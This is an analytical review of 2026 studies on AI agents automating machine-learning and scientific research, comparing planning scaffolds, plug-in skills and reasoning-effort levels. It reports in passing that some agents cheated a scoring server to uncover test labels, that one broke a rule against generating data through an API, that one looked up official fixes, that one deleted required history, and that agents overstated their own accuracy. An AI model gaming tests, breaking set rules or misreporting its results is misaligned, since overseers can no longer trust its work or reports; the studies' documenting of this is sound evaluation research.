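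Thirty runs each began with one of these ideas, which the agents had to implement first but could later abandon. In thirty other runs, the agents chose their own direction and reached similar scores. Giving five agents different directions from humans didn't help either. Teams kept improving while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly.

One possible explanation is that Opus 4.8 already chose well enough on these problems. Another is that the human ideas were poor hints. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and on three of them no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. An idea no better than the agent's own is unlikely to improve its results, even if the agent chooses badly. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came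 from about 150 attempts.

The agents also had considerable help with planning in both conditions. Before each run, four other agents surveyed the research literature. The scaffold then had each agent rank several candidate methods and write a short paper about its first choice before training anything. This amounts to an explicit planning phase, and Chen and colleagues don't report a condition without it. On sycophancy, agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. However, each condition had only one run, and the complete system's score differed by six points between two such comparisons.

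The literature may have guided the agents' choices more than the human ideas did. Anthropic reports that 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used a single published technique. Such narrowing does little harm when the technique works, and on two faults the agents switched from their first choice to another kind of training once it scored better. When Chen and colleagues added a judge that rejected unoriginal proposals, the winning methods became more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, though the judge was tested on only two faults.

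### The help that a scoring server gives

In both studies, people had already done an important part of the research by choosing a measurable target. Anthropic acknowledges that weak-to-strong supervision is "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success. An agent with such a measure doesn't need to spend long judging which approach is promising, because it can try several and compare their scores.

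The April agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. One trick was to change the answer to a single test example and see whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic detected and disqualified the cheating entries. But even the agents that didn't cheat chose methods by their scores on the test data, so the score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method would do on new examples.

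Results on new tasks were mixed. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers. It scored 0.47 on judging code, about double the researchers' result. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as the agents' most effective method. The researchers, however, identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the best method would have done. They suspect they measured Sonnet's preferences too crudely for the method to work. The failure is still a warning that agents may find approaches that suit only the models and data they were given.

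### Default agents on scientific problems

The same Claude model did less impressive work on a wider range of problems. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on improving the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, from forecasting forest carbon to detecting features on Mars. Each agent had twelve hours and eight H200 GPUs. It could use training data and any available validation data, but a separate agent ran the final test. All agents ran at maximum reasoning effort.

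At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the scores by an average of 10.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8% and Codex with GPT-5.4 by 4.4%. But Zhong and colleagues found three recurring weaknesses:

- Agents misjudged novelty. Claude repeatedly described a cosine learning-rate schedule, a standard way of reducing the learning rate during training, as a creative breakthrough.
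- They left GPUs idle or ran experiments one after another that could have run in parallel.
- They proposed varied ideas early, then narrowed their search. After finding a helpful change in the first hour, an agent often spent the rest of the run adjusting learning rates and random seeds around it.

Maximum reasoning effort didn't prevent the last problem, the one a planner might be expected to fix. The agents also organized their time very differently. Claude Opus kept checking results and revising its experiments for the full twelve hours. Codex was active for only about one hour, because it committed early to a long script of more than a hundred experiments and waited for it to finish without analyzing results along the way. Zhong and colleagues think this partly explains Codex's lower score, which fits Wen and colleagues' warning about committing in advance. However, the two agents also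 ran on different models.

Calling the agents mere parameter tuners goes too far, however. On six benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues limited Claude Opus to tuning the existing settings with standard search algorithms. It improved the scores by an average of 2.8%, compared with 19.9% when it could also change the architecture, loss function and other parts of the method. Most of its gains on these benchmarks therefore depended on changes that tuning couldn't make, even if those changes were familiar.

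One benchmark shows how much a single choice can matter. PFDelta asks a model to predict how electricity flows through a power grid, and the error measures how far the predictions violate the laws of physics. In two of four runs, Claude found a useful reformulation of the training objective and reduced the error by about 65%. In the other two, it missed the idea and reduced the error by about 31%. In the terms of the expected-score formula, the chance of choosing the better approach was about one half:

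0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 31% = 48%

If the agent had found the idea every time and carried it out equally well, its average would have risen by 17 points. So an outside planner could have helped a lot, even with the agent working at maximum effort.

### What the plug-in skills changed

Zhong and colleagues then wrote three plug-in skills, short instruction documents that an agent loads during a run. The research skill gives the agent the persona of a scientist who despises parameter tuning. Four helper agents review the literature on the scientific field and on machine learning, and the main agent may not explore the code until they finish. The main agent then sorts its ideas into ambitious experiments and safer ones, writes a hypothesis for each ambitious experiment, and asks whether an expert would find it surprising. It moves any parameter changes it presented as bold ideas to the safer group.

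The experiment skill requires the agent to run the ambitious experiments first, keep every GPU busy and diagnose failures before giving up on an idea. An hourly checklist covers whether the agent has drifted into tuning or abandoned any ambitious experiments without a fair trial.

The table compares the same agents with and without the skills. The last column is the median change across the benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

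| Agent | Average improvement without / with skills | Benchmarks where skills helped | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% / 20.1% | 18 of 20 | 4.8 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.4% / 8.1% | 12 of 20 | 0.9 points |

A written plan and hourly reviews almost doubled Claude's average improvement at maximum effort, which suggests that long reasoning had not fully replaced explicit planning. The evidence from Codex is much weaker, since the plan and reviews barely changed its typical result and most of its average gain came from a few benchmarks.

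The skills did change which approaches agents tried. On the forest-carbon benchmark, Claude by default combined 14 copies of the existing kind of model, which took about 49 GPU-hours to train. With the skills, it switched to an architecture that predicts all the years at once. The new version took less than 6 GPU-hours and raised the improvement from 14.7% to 35.3%.

The example that Zhong and colleagues present as the clearest scientific insight is less convincing. On PFDelta, the skills raised Claude's improvement from 64.4% to 91.0%. The agent trained a model directly on the physical laws, then used the model's prediction as a starting point for solving the power-flow equations. But the benchmark doesn't count running time, and Zhong and colleagues note elsewhere that an agent can get an almost perfect score by calling an exact solver. Part of the gain may come from this loophole.

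It is also hard to credit the gains to planning alone, because the skills combined a plan with literature searches, better use of hardware and regular reviews, and Zhong and colleagues don't report testing these parts separately. They also designed the skills after studying failures on the same benchmarks, and acknowledge that the gains may not carry over to other benchmarks. Even so, the skills are a more substantial intervention than the two simple loops compared by Ríos-García and colleagues, who attributed 1.5% of the explained variation in success to the scaffold.

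Both this study and Wen and colleagues' experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, so a difference between models can't explain why structure helped in one and hurt in the other. The kind of structure may. Wen and colleagues' failed workflow fixed the order of steps for every idea, while the skills were mostly guidance on which ideas to spend time on and when to reconsider, much like the starting directions that had pushed agents away from their usual choices. But the skills also imposed a strict order at the start of each run, and nobody has tested the two kinds of structure against each other.

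Longer runs showed the limits of the skills. Zhong and colleagues gave two agents three days on a harder version of PFDelta and on the forest-carbon benchmark. On PFDelta, Claude tried many architectures in the first 12 hours, then spent the remaining 60 tuning learning rates, despite the hourly checklist. Well into its run, Codex combined a learned prediction with a fast solver and cut the error by 99.5%. On forest carbon, neither agent rediscovered the architecture that had worked well in the shorter run. Codex blended the predictions of dozens of models until its validation error fell by 37%, but its final test error was 25% higher than that of the published model it started from.

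## AI4AI-Bench: reasoning effort and what agents choose to change

Zhong and colleagues ran every agent at maximum effort, so their results can't show whether more reasoning changes what an agent tries. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the effort setting and recorded which part of a training procedure each agent rewrote. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score roughly doubled. This change of approach counts against the view that long reasoning only improves execution, but it explains only about half of the rise in scores.

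### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has ten research repositories, each with the code for one training algorithm and the model it starts from. An agent gets four hours and one B300 GPU to improve the algorithm. It can edit all the code, run its own training experiments and run a quick test as often as it likes. The benchmark then keeps only the edited source code, not any weights the agent trained. It applies the edits to a fresh copy of the repository and trains the starting model for up to twelve hours. An evaluator that the agent could not use tests the last three saved versions of the model and keeps the best result. The original code goes through the same procedure.

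The evaluator is hidden, but its data are not always new to the agent. In the task of averaging image classifiers, for example, the quick test uses 2,000 images and the final test uses 10,000 from the same collection.

Because the ten final tests use different units, Chi and colleagues convert every result to one scale. A model that knows nothing about the task scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.0. On every task except pruning, the score for a result better than the original is

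score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − original) / (optimum − original)

An agent that raises a pass rate from 42.4% to 62.2% closes about a third of the gap to 100%, so it scores 0.409. The pruning task measures perplexity, a language model's uncertainty about the next token, and its score applies the same formula to the logarithm of each value. The table gives the best result on each task.

| Training algorithm | Final test | Original | Best run | Best score |
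|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Programming problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.111 |
| Reinforcement learning over many moves | Sokoban puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Distillation from a larger model | AIME problems solved | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.121 |
| Reward modeling | Better reply identified | 74.9% | 77.1% | 0.179 |
| Preference optimization | Instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.409 |
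| Reinforcement learning for an image generator | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.714 |
| Unlearning | Balance of forgetting and usefulness | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.207 |
| Graph diffusion | Error in modeling molecules (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.129 |
| Weight averaging | Images classified correctly | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.143 |
| Pruning | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.420 |

A perfect result is often out of reach, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor research. For example, twelve hours of training probably can't make a 1.5-billion-parameter model solve every AIME problem. On six of the ten tasks, no run scored above 0.21. Differences between averages therefore come mostly from the other four tasks: Sokoban, image generation, preference optimization and pruning.

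Chi and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) in Codex at six effort levels, from none to max. They ran Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code at five levels, because that scaffold doesn't offer "none", and Kimi K3 in Claude Code only at its highest level. Each of the 29 configurations ran once per task. The average score over all 290 runs was 0.166, and 124 runs scored below 0.1, meaning they produced a worse model than the original code or no model.

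### Sorting changes into two kinds

Previous benchmarks left it unclear whether agents were inventing better algorithms or tuning existing ones. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which an agent could rewrite a whole training script, but its edits behaved like a search over settings and performed worse than standard search algorithms. AI4AI-Bench therefore checks what each agent changed. A separate language model read the edited lines of every submission and sorted the changes into eight families.

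Four families change how the run goes: the length of training and how often the model is saved, settings such as the learning rate, which saved version to keep, and how many weights the training can adjust. The other four change how the model learns: the loss, the source of supervision, the rule for updating the weights, and the training data. In the cracked-parts task, tuning the learning rate would be a run change, and giving cracks more weight in the loss would be a learning change. A reviewer can find the second change by reading the code but would miss it by counting strategic phrases.

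Most submissions fell into several families, so the main division is between those that made at least one learning change and those that made none. Excluding Kimi K3 and 17 submissions with nothing to classify, 122 of 263 made a learning change. They most often changed the loss (87), followed by supervision (66), and only 21 changed the data. The other 141 submissions changed only the run.

Submissions with a learning change averaged 0.226, and those without one averaged 0.126. The gap of 0.100 has a standard error of 0.022, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Submissions with a learning change also averaged higher within four of the five models. Excluding the Sokoban task cuts the gap almost in half, with averages of 0.182 and 0.128.

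Nearly every submission (96%) changed the length of training or the saving of checkpoints, but this doesn't show that the agents avoided more ambitious changes. The published instructions for the Sokoban task require agents to submit a long-running training recipe and let them decide when to save the model. The original code for that task trains for only 46 minutes, so an agent could also try to beat it just by using more of the twelve hours available.

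The labels are less certain than the scores. Chi and colleagues report no human check of them, and a small extra term in the loss gets the same "learning change" label as a completely new algorithm. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making software faster, also uses language models to label changes, but it estimates how common a behavior is from a separate review of random samples. A similar review would show whether the labeling model labels some high-effort submissions as learning changes only because they edit more code.

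### What changed with effort

The table shows the share of classified submissions with a learning change at each effort level. The averages for the middle levels and most of the averages for the GPT-5.6 models come from adding up the published scores.

| Effort | Share with a learning change | Average score, all models | Average score, GPT-5.6 models | Runs without a usable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
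| None | 8% | 0.094 | 0.094 | 6 of 30 |
| Low | 39% | 0.151 | 0.128 | 6 of 50 |
| Medium | 33% | 0.160 | 0.134 | 3 of 50 |
| High | 49% | 0.195 | 0.161 | 2 of 50 |
| Xhigh | 65% | 0.163 | 0.162 | 1 of 50 |
| Max | 64% | 0.196 | 0.204 | 1 of 60 |

At the lowest reasoning effort, agents on average made the algorithm slightly worse. The average for the GPT-5.6 models rose with each increase in effort, though only barely from high to xhigh. No individual model improved at every step.

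The first row covers only the GPT-5.6 models, so comparisons with the other rows need care. With 30 runs at that level, its 8.0% share must represent two of 25 submissions. More than half of the 56-point rise in learning changes occurs between this row and the next, where the two Claude models first appear. Some of that rise, from 8% to 39%, could therefore reflect what the Claude models tend to change, since models differ in this respect. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra modified the training program more often than the data on four of five tasks, while Qwen-3.8-Max favored the data on all five. Chi and colleagues don't give the shares for the GPT-5.6 models alone.

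The same five models ran at every effort level from low to max, so the smaller but still substantial rise from 39% to 64% doesn't have this problem.

Higher effort also gave agents more evidence. In the GPT-5.6 configurations, the median number of evaluations during the four hours rose from 4 to 16, the number of edited lines from 18 to 246 and the output from 11,000 to 109,000 tokens. Some of the rise in learning changes may therefore come from the extra evaluations rather than better initial judgment. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) also finds that higher effort can fundamentally change an agent's strategy, often by adding checks of its own work.

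### A pruning submission

One of the largest gains came on a pruning task, in which the agent has to set about 70% of the weights in OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to zero. The original code scores the weights using the model's activations, which are the values its layers compute as it processes text. It then prunes in one pass, with no further training. The pruned model has a perplexity of 53.4, meaning it is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 53 equally likely ones.

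One agent turned this into a training task. Its program uses a different rule to choose which weights to keep and to update them. It then trains the pruned model's layers to match the original's. Finally, it fine-tunes the whole model for 666 steps to match the original's predictions, while keeping the removed weights at zero. Perplexity fell to just over 13, which gives a score of about 0.42.

An early attempt at this approach had a perplexity of 572, more than ten times that of the original method. The agent traced this to a step that decides how to distribute the remaining weights. The step passed data through the network and overwrote the first layer's input, so the pruning code read activations from layer 31 where it needed those for layer 0. An agent that judged the idea by its first score would probably have dropped it and returned to tuning. Choosing to add training worked only because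 the agent also found the bug.

Part of the gain also comes from extra computation, because the rules allow training in this task and the original code does none. Extended reasoning wasn't necessary for a good result. With reasoning set to none, GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the perplexity to 20.9 and scored 0.312, about two thirds of the way from the original algorithm's score to the best score.

A submission to the weight-averaging task shows how execution can help an agent choose a better method. The task is to combine 72 versions of an image classifier into one, and the original code simply averages them. One agent first loaded the relevant weights of all 72 into GPU memory, which cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds. At the original speed, it could have run only about 75 tests in four hours. The agent then compared five methods and found two that scored about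 70% on its own test, against 68.8% for the simple average. One was a greedy soup, which adds versions one at a time and keeps those that help, and the other learned how much weight to give each version.

More reasoning effort made little difference on this task. In the final test, 17 of the 29 configurations reached the same accuracy, 69.4%, including at least one at every effort level. Many agents may have settled on the same method.

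Chi and colleagues note that the agents that produced their best examples built a way to measure or diagnose the problem before acting, and they describe this as rare. But they chose these examples from successful submissions and don't report how often unsuccessful agents did the same.

### How much of the gain comes from choice

Chi and colleagues conclude that effort works by making an agent "attempt the thing that pays", and not by making the attempt better. They point out that the rise in the average score, 0.102, is about what a learning change is worth, 0.100. The match would support their conclusion if the share of submissions with a learning change had risen from 0% to 100%. It rose by only 56 percentage points. Treating the two kinds of submission as two approaches in the expected-score formula gives

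gain from choice = 0.56 × 0.100 = 0.056

This is about 55% of the rise. The remaining 0.046 covers everything else, including better execution and more completed runs. Chi and colleagues don't make this calculation. It is rough and uses averages pooled over models, tasks and effort levels, so the exact percentage means little.

The rest of the rise comes mostly from agents at the lowest effort level, which scored much worse than their mix of approaches would predict, while high-effort agents scored about as predicted. If each kind of submission had scored its pooled average at every effort level, the overall average would have been 0.134 at the lowest level and 0.190 at the highest. The actual averages were 0.094 and 0.196.

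Failed runs are a large part of this shortfall. Nineteen runs failed in execution and produced nothing the evaluator could score, 12 of them at the two lowest levels. Eight ended without a usable patch. In the other 11, the agent submitted a complete patch, but the 12-hour run left no valid result, usually because the code never saved a model that the evaluator could load. Leaving out failed runs at both ends reduces the 0.102 rise to about 0.08.

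The split is similar for the five models that ran at both low and max. Their average rose from 0.151 to 0.200, and a 25-point shift toward learning changes would account for 0.025 of that, again about half. With failed runs excluded, their average rose by only 0.033. Most of the rest of the gain could therefore come from having fewer failed runs, leaving little to be explained by better work in completed runs. On that narrower point, these data fit Chi and colleagues' conclusion fairly well.

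The calculation could overstate the role of choice, because nobody assigned agents at random to change the loss or tune the settings. Stronger models and agents working at higher effort make learning changes more often, but they may also write better code, in which case part of the 0.100 gap comes from execution. The Sokoban task also inflates the gap, which is 0.054 on the other nine tasks. With that gap and the same 56-point shift, choice would account for about 0.030 of a rise of 0.075, or 40%.

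The calculation could also understate the role of choice, because it uses only two broad categories. On Sokoban, adjusting the reward and replacing reinforcement learning both count as learning changes, but they can lead to very different scores. If higher effort helps an agent pick the better of the two, the calculation attributes the improvement to execution.

An experimenter could separate these explanations better by telling some agents at each effort level which part of the algorithm to change and letting the others choose. If low-effort agents caught up with high-effort ones when given this hint, their main weakness would have been choosing what to change. Chi and colleagues have released the scored submissions, so other researchers can at least compare the two kinds of change within a single model and effort level.

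The benchmark also has no separate planning phase, so it covers only the unplanned half of the two-by-two test. It shows that unplanned agents choose differently at high effort, but not that a written plan would help them less. The agents still received some guidance. The Sokoban instructions tell the agent to consider, before it submits, which plausible directions it hasn't tested, and about 70% of the instruction text is the same for all ten tasks.

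### Claude Opus 5 and the Sokoban task

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of any model, 0.250, but did best at medium effort. Most of its decline at higher effort came from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Excluding Sokoban from its averages changes the ranking of the effort levels.

| Effort | All ten tasks | Without Sokoban | Without Sokoban and image generation |
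|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.272 | 0.191 | 0.162 |
| Medium | 0.288 | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| High | 0.278 | 0.197 | 0.193 |
| Xhigh | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.151 |
| Max | 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.171 |

The original Sokoban code uses GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model, which then solves 87 of 512 test puzzles. The agents with perfect scores replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated many puzzles, labeled each step with the best move and fine-tuned the model on those moves. One agent also let the model play and added every position it reached, with the correct move, to the training data.

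The choice of approach seems to have been decisive here. Of the 29 configurations, eight solved at least 88% of the puzzles, one solved 55%, and the remaining 20 solved 27% or fewer or produced no usable model. The eight successes didn't become steadily more common as reasoning effort increased. Two were at low, one at medium, three at high, none at xhigh and two at max. The task instructions state that agents don't have to keep GRPO.

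Opus solved every test puzzle at low, medium and high effort, but only 21% at xhigh and 23% at max. Low effort was enough to choose the winning approach and carry it out, while much higher effort didn't guarantee either. Each level was run only once, so the difference between levels could easily be chance. An agent with a 60% chance of success at every level would succeed in three of five runs on average.

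Without Sokoban, Opus did best at max effort, but this result again depends on one task, image generation, where it scored 0.714 at max and 0.263 at medium. That task's final test appears to use the same aesthetic scorer that supplies the reward during training, so the trained model may have learned to exploit the scorer's quirks instead of making better images. With both tasks left out, Opus again did best at medium.

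The effort setting may also have changed Opus's behavior less than that of the GPT-5.6 models. Running ten tasks with Opus cost $181 at low effort and $195 at max, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra's cost rose from $35 to $346. If Opus did almost the same amount of work at every level, its scores show little about what additional reasoning does.

### Newer models

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports that agents built on newer models still often choose badly. RSI Bench, from the research group Scale Labs, has 45 tasks in AI research and development and gives each model three attempts at every task. Its scores also measure how far an agent closes the gap between a baseline and a perfect result, but the baseline scores 0 instead of 0.1. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap. On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language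 model, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

Yi and Gosai attribute the failures partly to agents stopping early and testing the wrong ideas, even though every model ran at high to maximum effort. They don't report how often each problem occurred or compare effort levels. Their results suggest that agents running at high effort could still make better choices, but don't show whether a planner would help them do so.

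## Other tests of reasoning effort in research tasks

On AI4AI-Bench, the GPT-5.6 models' average scores rose with each increase in reasoning effort. Other studies from 2026 varied reasoning effort on different kinds of work, and in several of them the highest level did not give the best result. This may be because agents make worse decisions after thinking longer, or because they hit a limit on time or text before they can finish.

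### Running out of context or time

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one H100 GPU to train a small base model for a particular test, such as competition mathematics or function calling (writing a correct request to another program). The agents chose their own methods and received no starter code or training data. Four base models and seven tests made 28 tasks. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had trained for general use. Rank and colleagues varied the effort setting on two OpenAI models.

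| Agent's model and effort | Average score | Tokens per run | Time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, low | 15.5% | 1.05 million | 3 h 45 min |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, medium | 19.7% | 0.96 million | 4 h 3 min |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, high | 17.2% | 1.89 million | 5 h 29 min |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, medium | 13.8% | 10.6 million | 53 min |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, high | 17.8% | 29.1 million | 1 h 39 min |

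GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best at medium effort. When a run exceeds the model's 400,000-token context window, the scaffold compresses the earlier text. High-effort runs used almost twice as many tokens as medium-effort ones, so they were compressed more often, and Rank and colleagues believe this lowered the score. The explanation is plausible, since compression can delete an implicit plan. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that the rules barred it from generating training data with OpenAI's API. More than four hours later, it did so anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context.

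Rank and colleagues didn't test this explanation, for instance by comparing runs with more and less compression. GPT-5.3 Codex improved at high effort even though it used 2.8 times as many tokens. The 2.5-point drop for GPT-5.1 Codex Max could also be chance. The effort comparison reports a standard deviation of 8.3 points for the model's medium-effort score, although the main results report 2.5 points for the same score.

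The gain for GPT-5.3 Codex is uncertain too. By the benchmark's weighting, more than half of it comes from function calling, where the score rose from 14.8% to 45.5% but had a standard deviation of 38 points at high effort. Rank and colleagues read the agents' training scripts and found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Only the Claude agents added reinforcement learning. So GPT-5.3 Codex didn't gain by switching to a different kind of training, whereas the agents in AI4AI-Bench rewrote more of the algorithm at higher effort. It may have chosen better training data or worked longer, which the time limit allowed, since even its high-effort runs used less than two of the ten hours.

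Time limits may explain a similar result from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Its blog post *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that its coding agent rose from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, after LangChain changed only the scaffold. Plushcap's summary of the post gives the model as GPT-5.2 Codex and the overall improvement as 52.8% to 66.5%.

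One change was to vary reasoning effort by stage. According to Noa on AI, the agent scored 53.9% with the highest effort (xhigh) throughout and 63.6% with the next level down (high) throughout. It scored 66.5% with xhigh for planning and final verification and high for implementation.

This is a vendor's test of its own product. Noa on AI and Blockchain News both attribute the 53.9% to timeouts, so the result doesn't show that long reasoning made the implementation worse. Terminal-Bench has strict time limits, and an agent that thinks at length before every command may not finish. With more time, xhigh throughout might have scored highest.

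The advantage over high effort throughout was only 2.9 points, or between two and three tasks if the benchmark has 89 tasks, as its next version does. According to Noa on AI, LangChain didn't find large differences between ways of dividing the effort. No reported run used extra effort for planning alone, so the gain could come entirely from better checking. The result fits OpenAI's advice to reserve high effort for deep planning, but supports it only weakly.

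### A wider search without clearly better choices

Extra reasoning could improve an agent's choice of approach by making it consider more options. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with records of a word game in which players form words from a few letters and can ask their neighbors in a network for more. The agents had to build a statistical model from the records of up to 19 sessions, and the researchers then tested the model on sessions the agents had not seen.

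He and colleagues varied six factors:

- the agent, either Codex with GPT-5.5 or Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7
- the task, either predicting a player's next action or simulating whole sessions
- which of two measures of accuracy the agent should optimize
- three effort levels (low, medium and xhigh for Codex; medium, high and max for Claude Code)
- which third of the sessions to hold back for the test
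- whether the agent could see all of the remaining data or about half

They ran each of the 144 combinations once and dropped four runs whose simulators broke the rules of the game too often. Between the lowest and highest effort levels, the median number of new tokens rose from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude Code and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex. The submitted programs grew from 165 lines for Claude Code and 127 for Codex to about 260 for both. The median number of candidate models the agents reported considering rose from 3 to 4 to 6.

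Accuracy did not reliably rise with effort. For each of the four measures, He and colleagues estimated the effect of effort separately, adjusting for the agent and the data. All four estimated trends were upward, but none of the overall effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Within each measure, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.28 for Claude Code and 0.01 for Codex. With at most 36 runs per measure, though, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

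He and colleagues also conclude that more effort lowers an agent's "utility". Their utility score adds accuracy and subtracts money and time with equal weight, so it falls whenever a run costs more or takes longer without becoming much more accurate. Different weights could reverse this conclusion for a research project where a better model is worth far more than the tokens cost.

In the prediction task, a wider search had little chance to matter because agents submitted gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, in 67 of 72 runs. In the simulation task, they used four kinds of simulator but often misjudged how good their own was, and an agent that can't tell which candidate is best gains little from considering six instead of three. On one measure, Claude Code overestimated its accuracy in 83% of runs, and higher effort didn't make the estimates more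 cautious. One maximum-effort agent reported a strong score for a simulator that obeyed the game's rules in only one of 900 simulations.

Effort had its clearest effect on a measure that compares how much simulated and real players change from one word to the next, perhaps because high-effort agents picked better designs more often. Simulators designed around these changes had a median error of about 0.16 on this measure, against 0.63 for those that replayed templates from the data. He et al. don't report the designs by effort level, so this explanation is untested.

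*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* looks at individual tasks instead of averages. Its agent tasks, which come from Terminal-Bench and a set of software repairs, are not research tasks, but they show how the effort setting affects an agent's methods. When GPT-5.6 Sol's effort increased from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models in the study lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest effort levels.

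Each agent had only one attempt per task at each effort level, so these losses don't show that more effort makes particular tasks harder. A model that solves a task half the time at both levels will succeed at the lower level and fail at the higher one in a quarter of comparisons. On another benchmark, with four attempts per task, the researchers found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them.

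The changes in method are better established. The original environment for the software repairs contained each project's history, including the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. Higher effort therefore made Sol more likely to look up the answer instead of working it out, a change of approach that would not help with an unsolved research problem. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol at xhigh still tried to find the fix online in 68.2% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

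Higher effort also led agents to check their work more. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The extra checks sometimes missed important errors. GLM-5.2 passed a task about cleaning up a software repository at lower effort, but at maximum effort it deleted part of the history that the grader required, despite running more checks.

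The study recommends starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after an outside check rejects the result. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4% compared with always using the highest effort. But only this policy allowed a second attempt, so a retry at the same effort might have helped as well. The policy also needs a reliable check of the finished work, which research projects often lack.

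### Measuring with a flawed simulator

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) compared the effect of more reasoning with that of hints on the same 66 tasks. Each task involves a plate of unknown material, heated at the front and cooling into the air at the back. The agent receives temperature readings from one experiment and can run up to four more, choosing the heater's power, the duration and the thermometer positions. It also receives a heat-flow simulator that it can fit to the readings. It must report how well the plate conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat from the back. For each value, it must give a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

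In a physics-wrong task, something happens in the plate that the simulator leaves out, and the agent has no correct simulator to switch to. The plate's conductivity may change with temperature, it may contain a glued joint, or it may lose heat by radiation from the front or through its sides. Nobody tells the agent about the flaw. The simulator can often match the readings closely anyway, by settling on wrong values for the material. For one plate with a joint, the best fit looked almost perfect but put the conductivity 12% too low. Of the 66 tasks, 38 are of this kind. The "real" plate is itself a more detailed simulation, so Weston and colleagues know the true values. They score each range with

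interval score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the true value

They measure both quantities on a logarithmic scale and average the result over the three properties, with lower scores being better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, a wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a narrow but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. They also report coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the ranges, which should be about 95% for a well-calibrated agent.

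At default effort, coverage on the physics-wrong tasks was 99% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 94% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 62% for Claude Opus 5.5, 56% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 49% for Claude Haiku 5.5. All five models predicted the result of an additional measurement within their stated range in every physics-wrong run, so a test of predictions alone would have missed this difference.

Astra succeeded mainly by choosing experiments in which the flawed simulator is accurate. For example, if conductivity changes with temperature, gentle heating keeps the plate near room temperature, where a constant conductivity is nearly right. Astra ran a low-power experiment in 70% of physics-wrong runs and Opus in 8%. Astra also based its final answer on a single set of readings in 96% of runs, usually one that the simulator fitted well. Opus did so in 39%, and more often fitted one compromise answer to several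 sets of readings that the simulator couldn't explain.

In a practice task where the true conductivity was 0.70, Opus heated the plate strongly every time and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. But its two fits gave lower values for gentler heating, and a straight line through them reaches 0.71 at zero heating, close to the true value.

### What hints achieved

Weston and colleagues added one of three hints to the prompts of the three Claude 5.5 models, leaving effort at its default:

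- General scientific practice, such as looking for patterns in the errors that remain after a fit and checking the simulator's numerical settings.
- A warning that the ranges from a fit assume the simulator is right, with advice to widen them to allow for its error.
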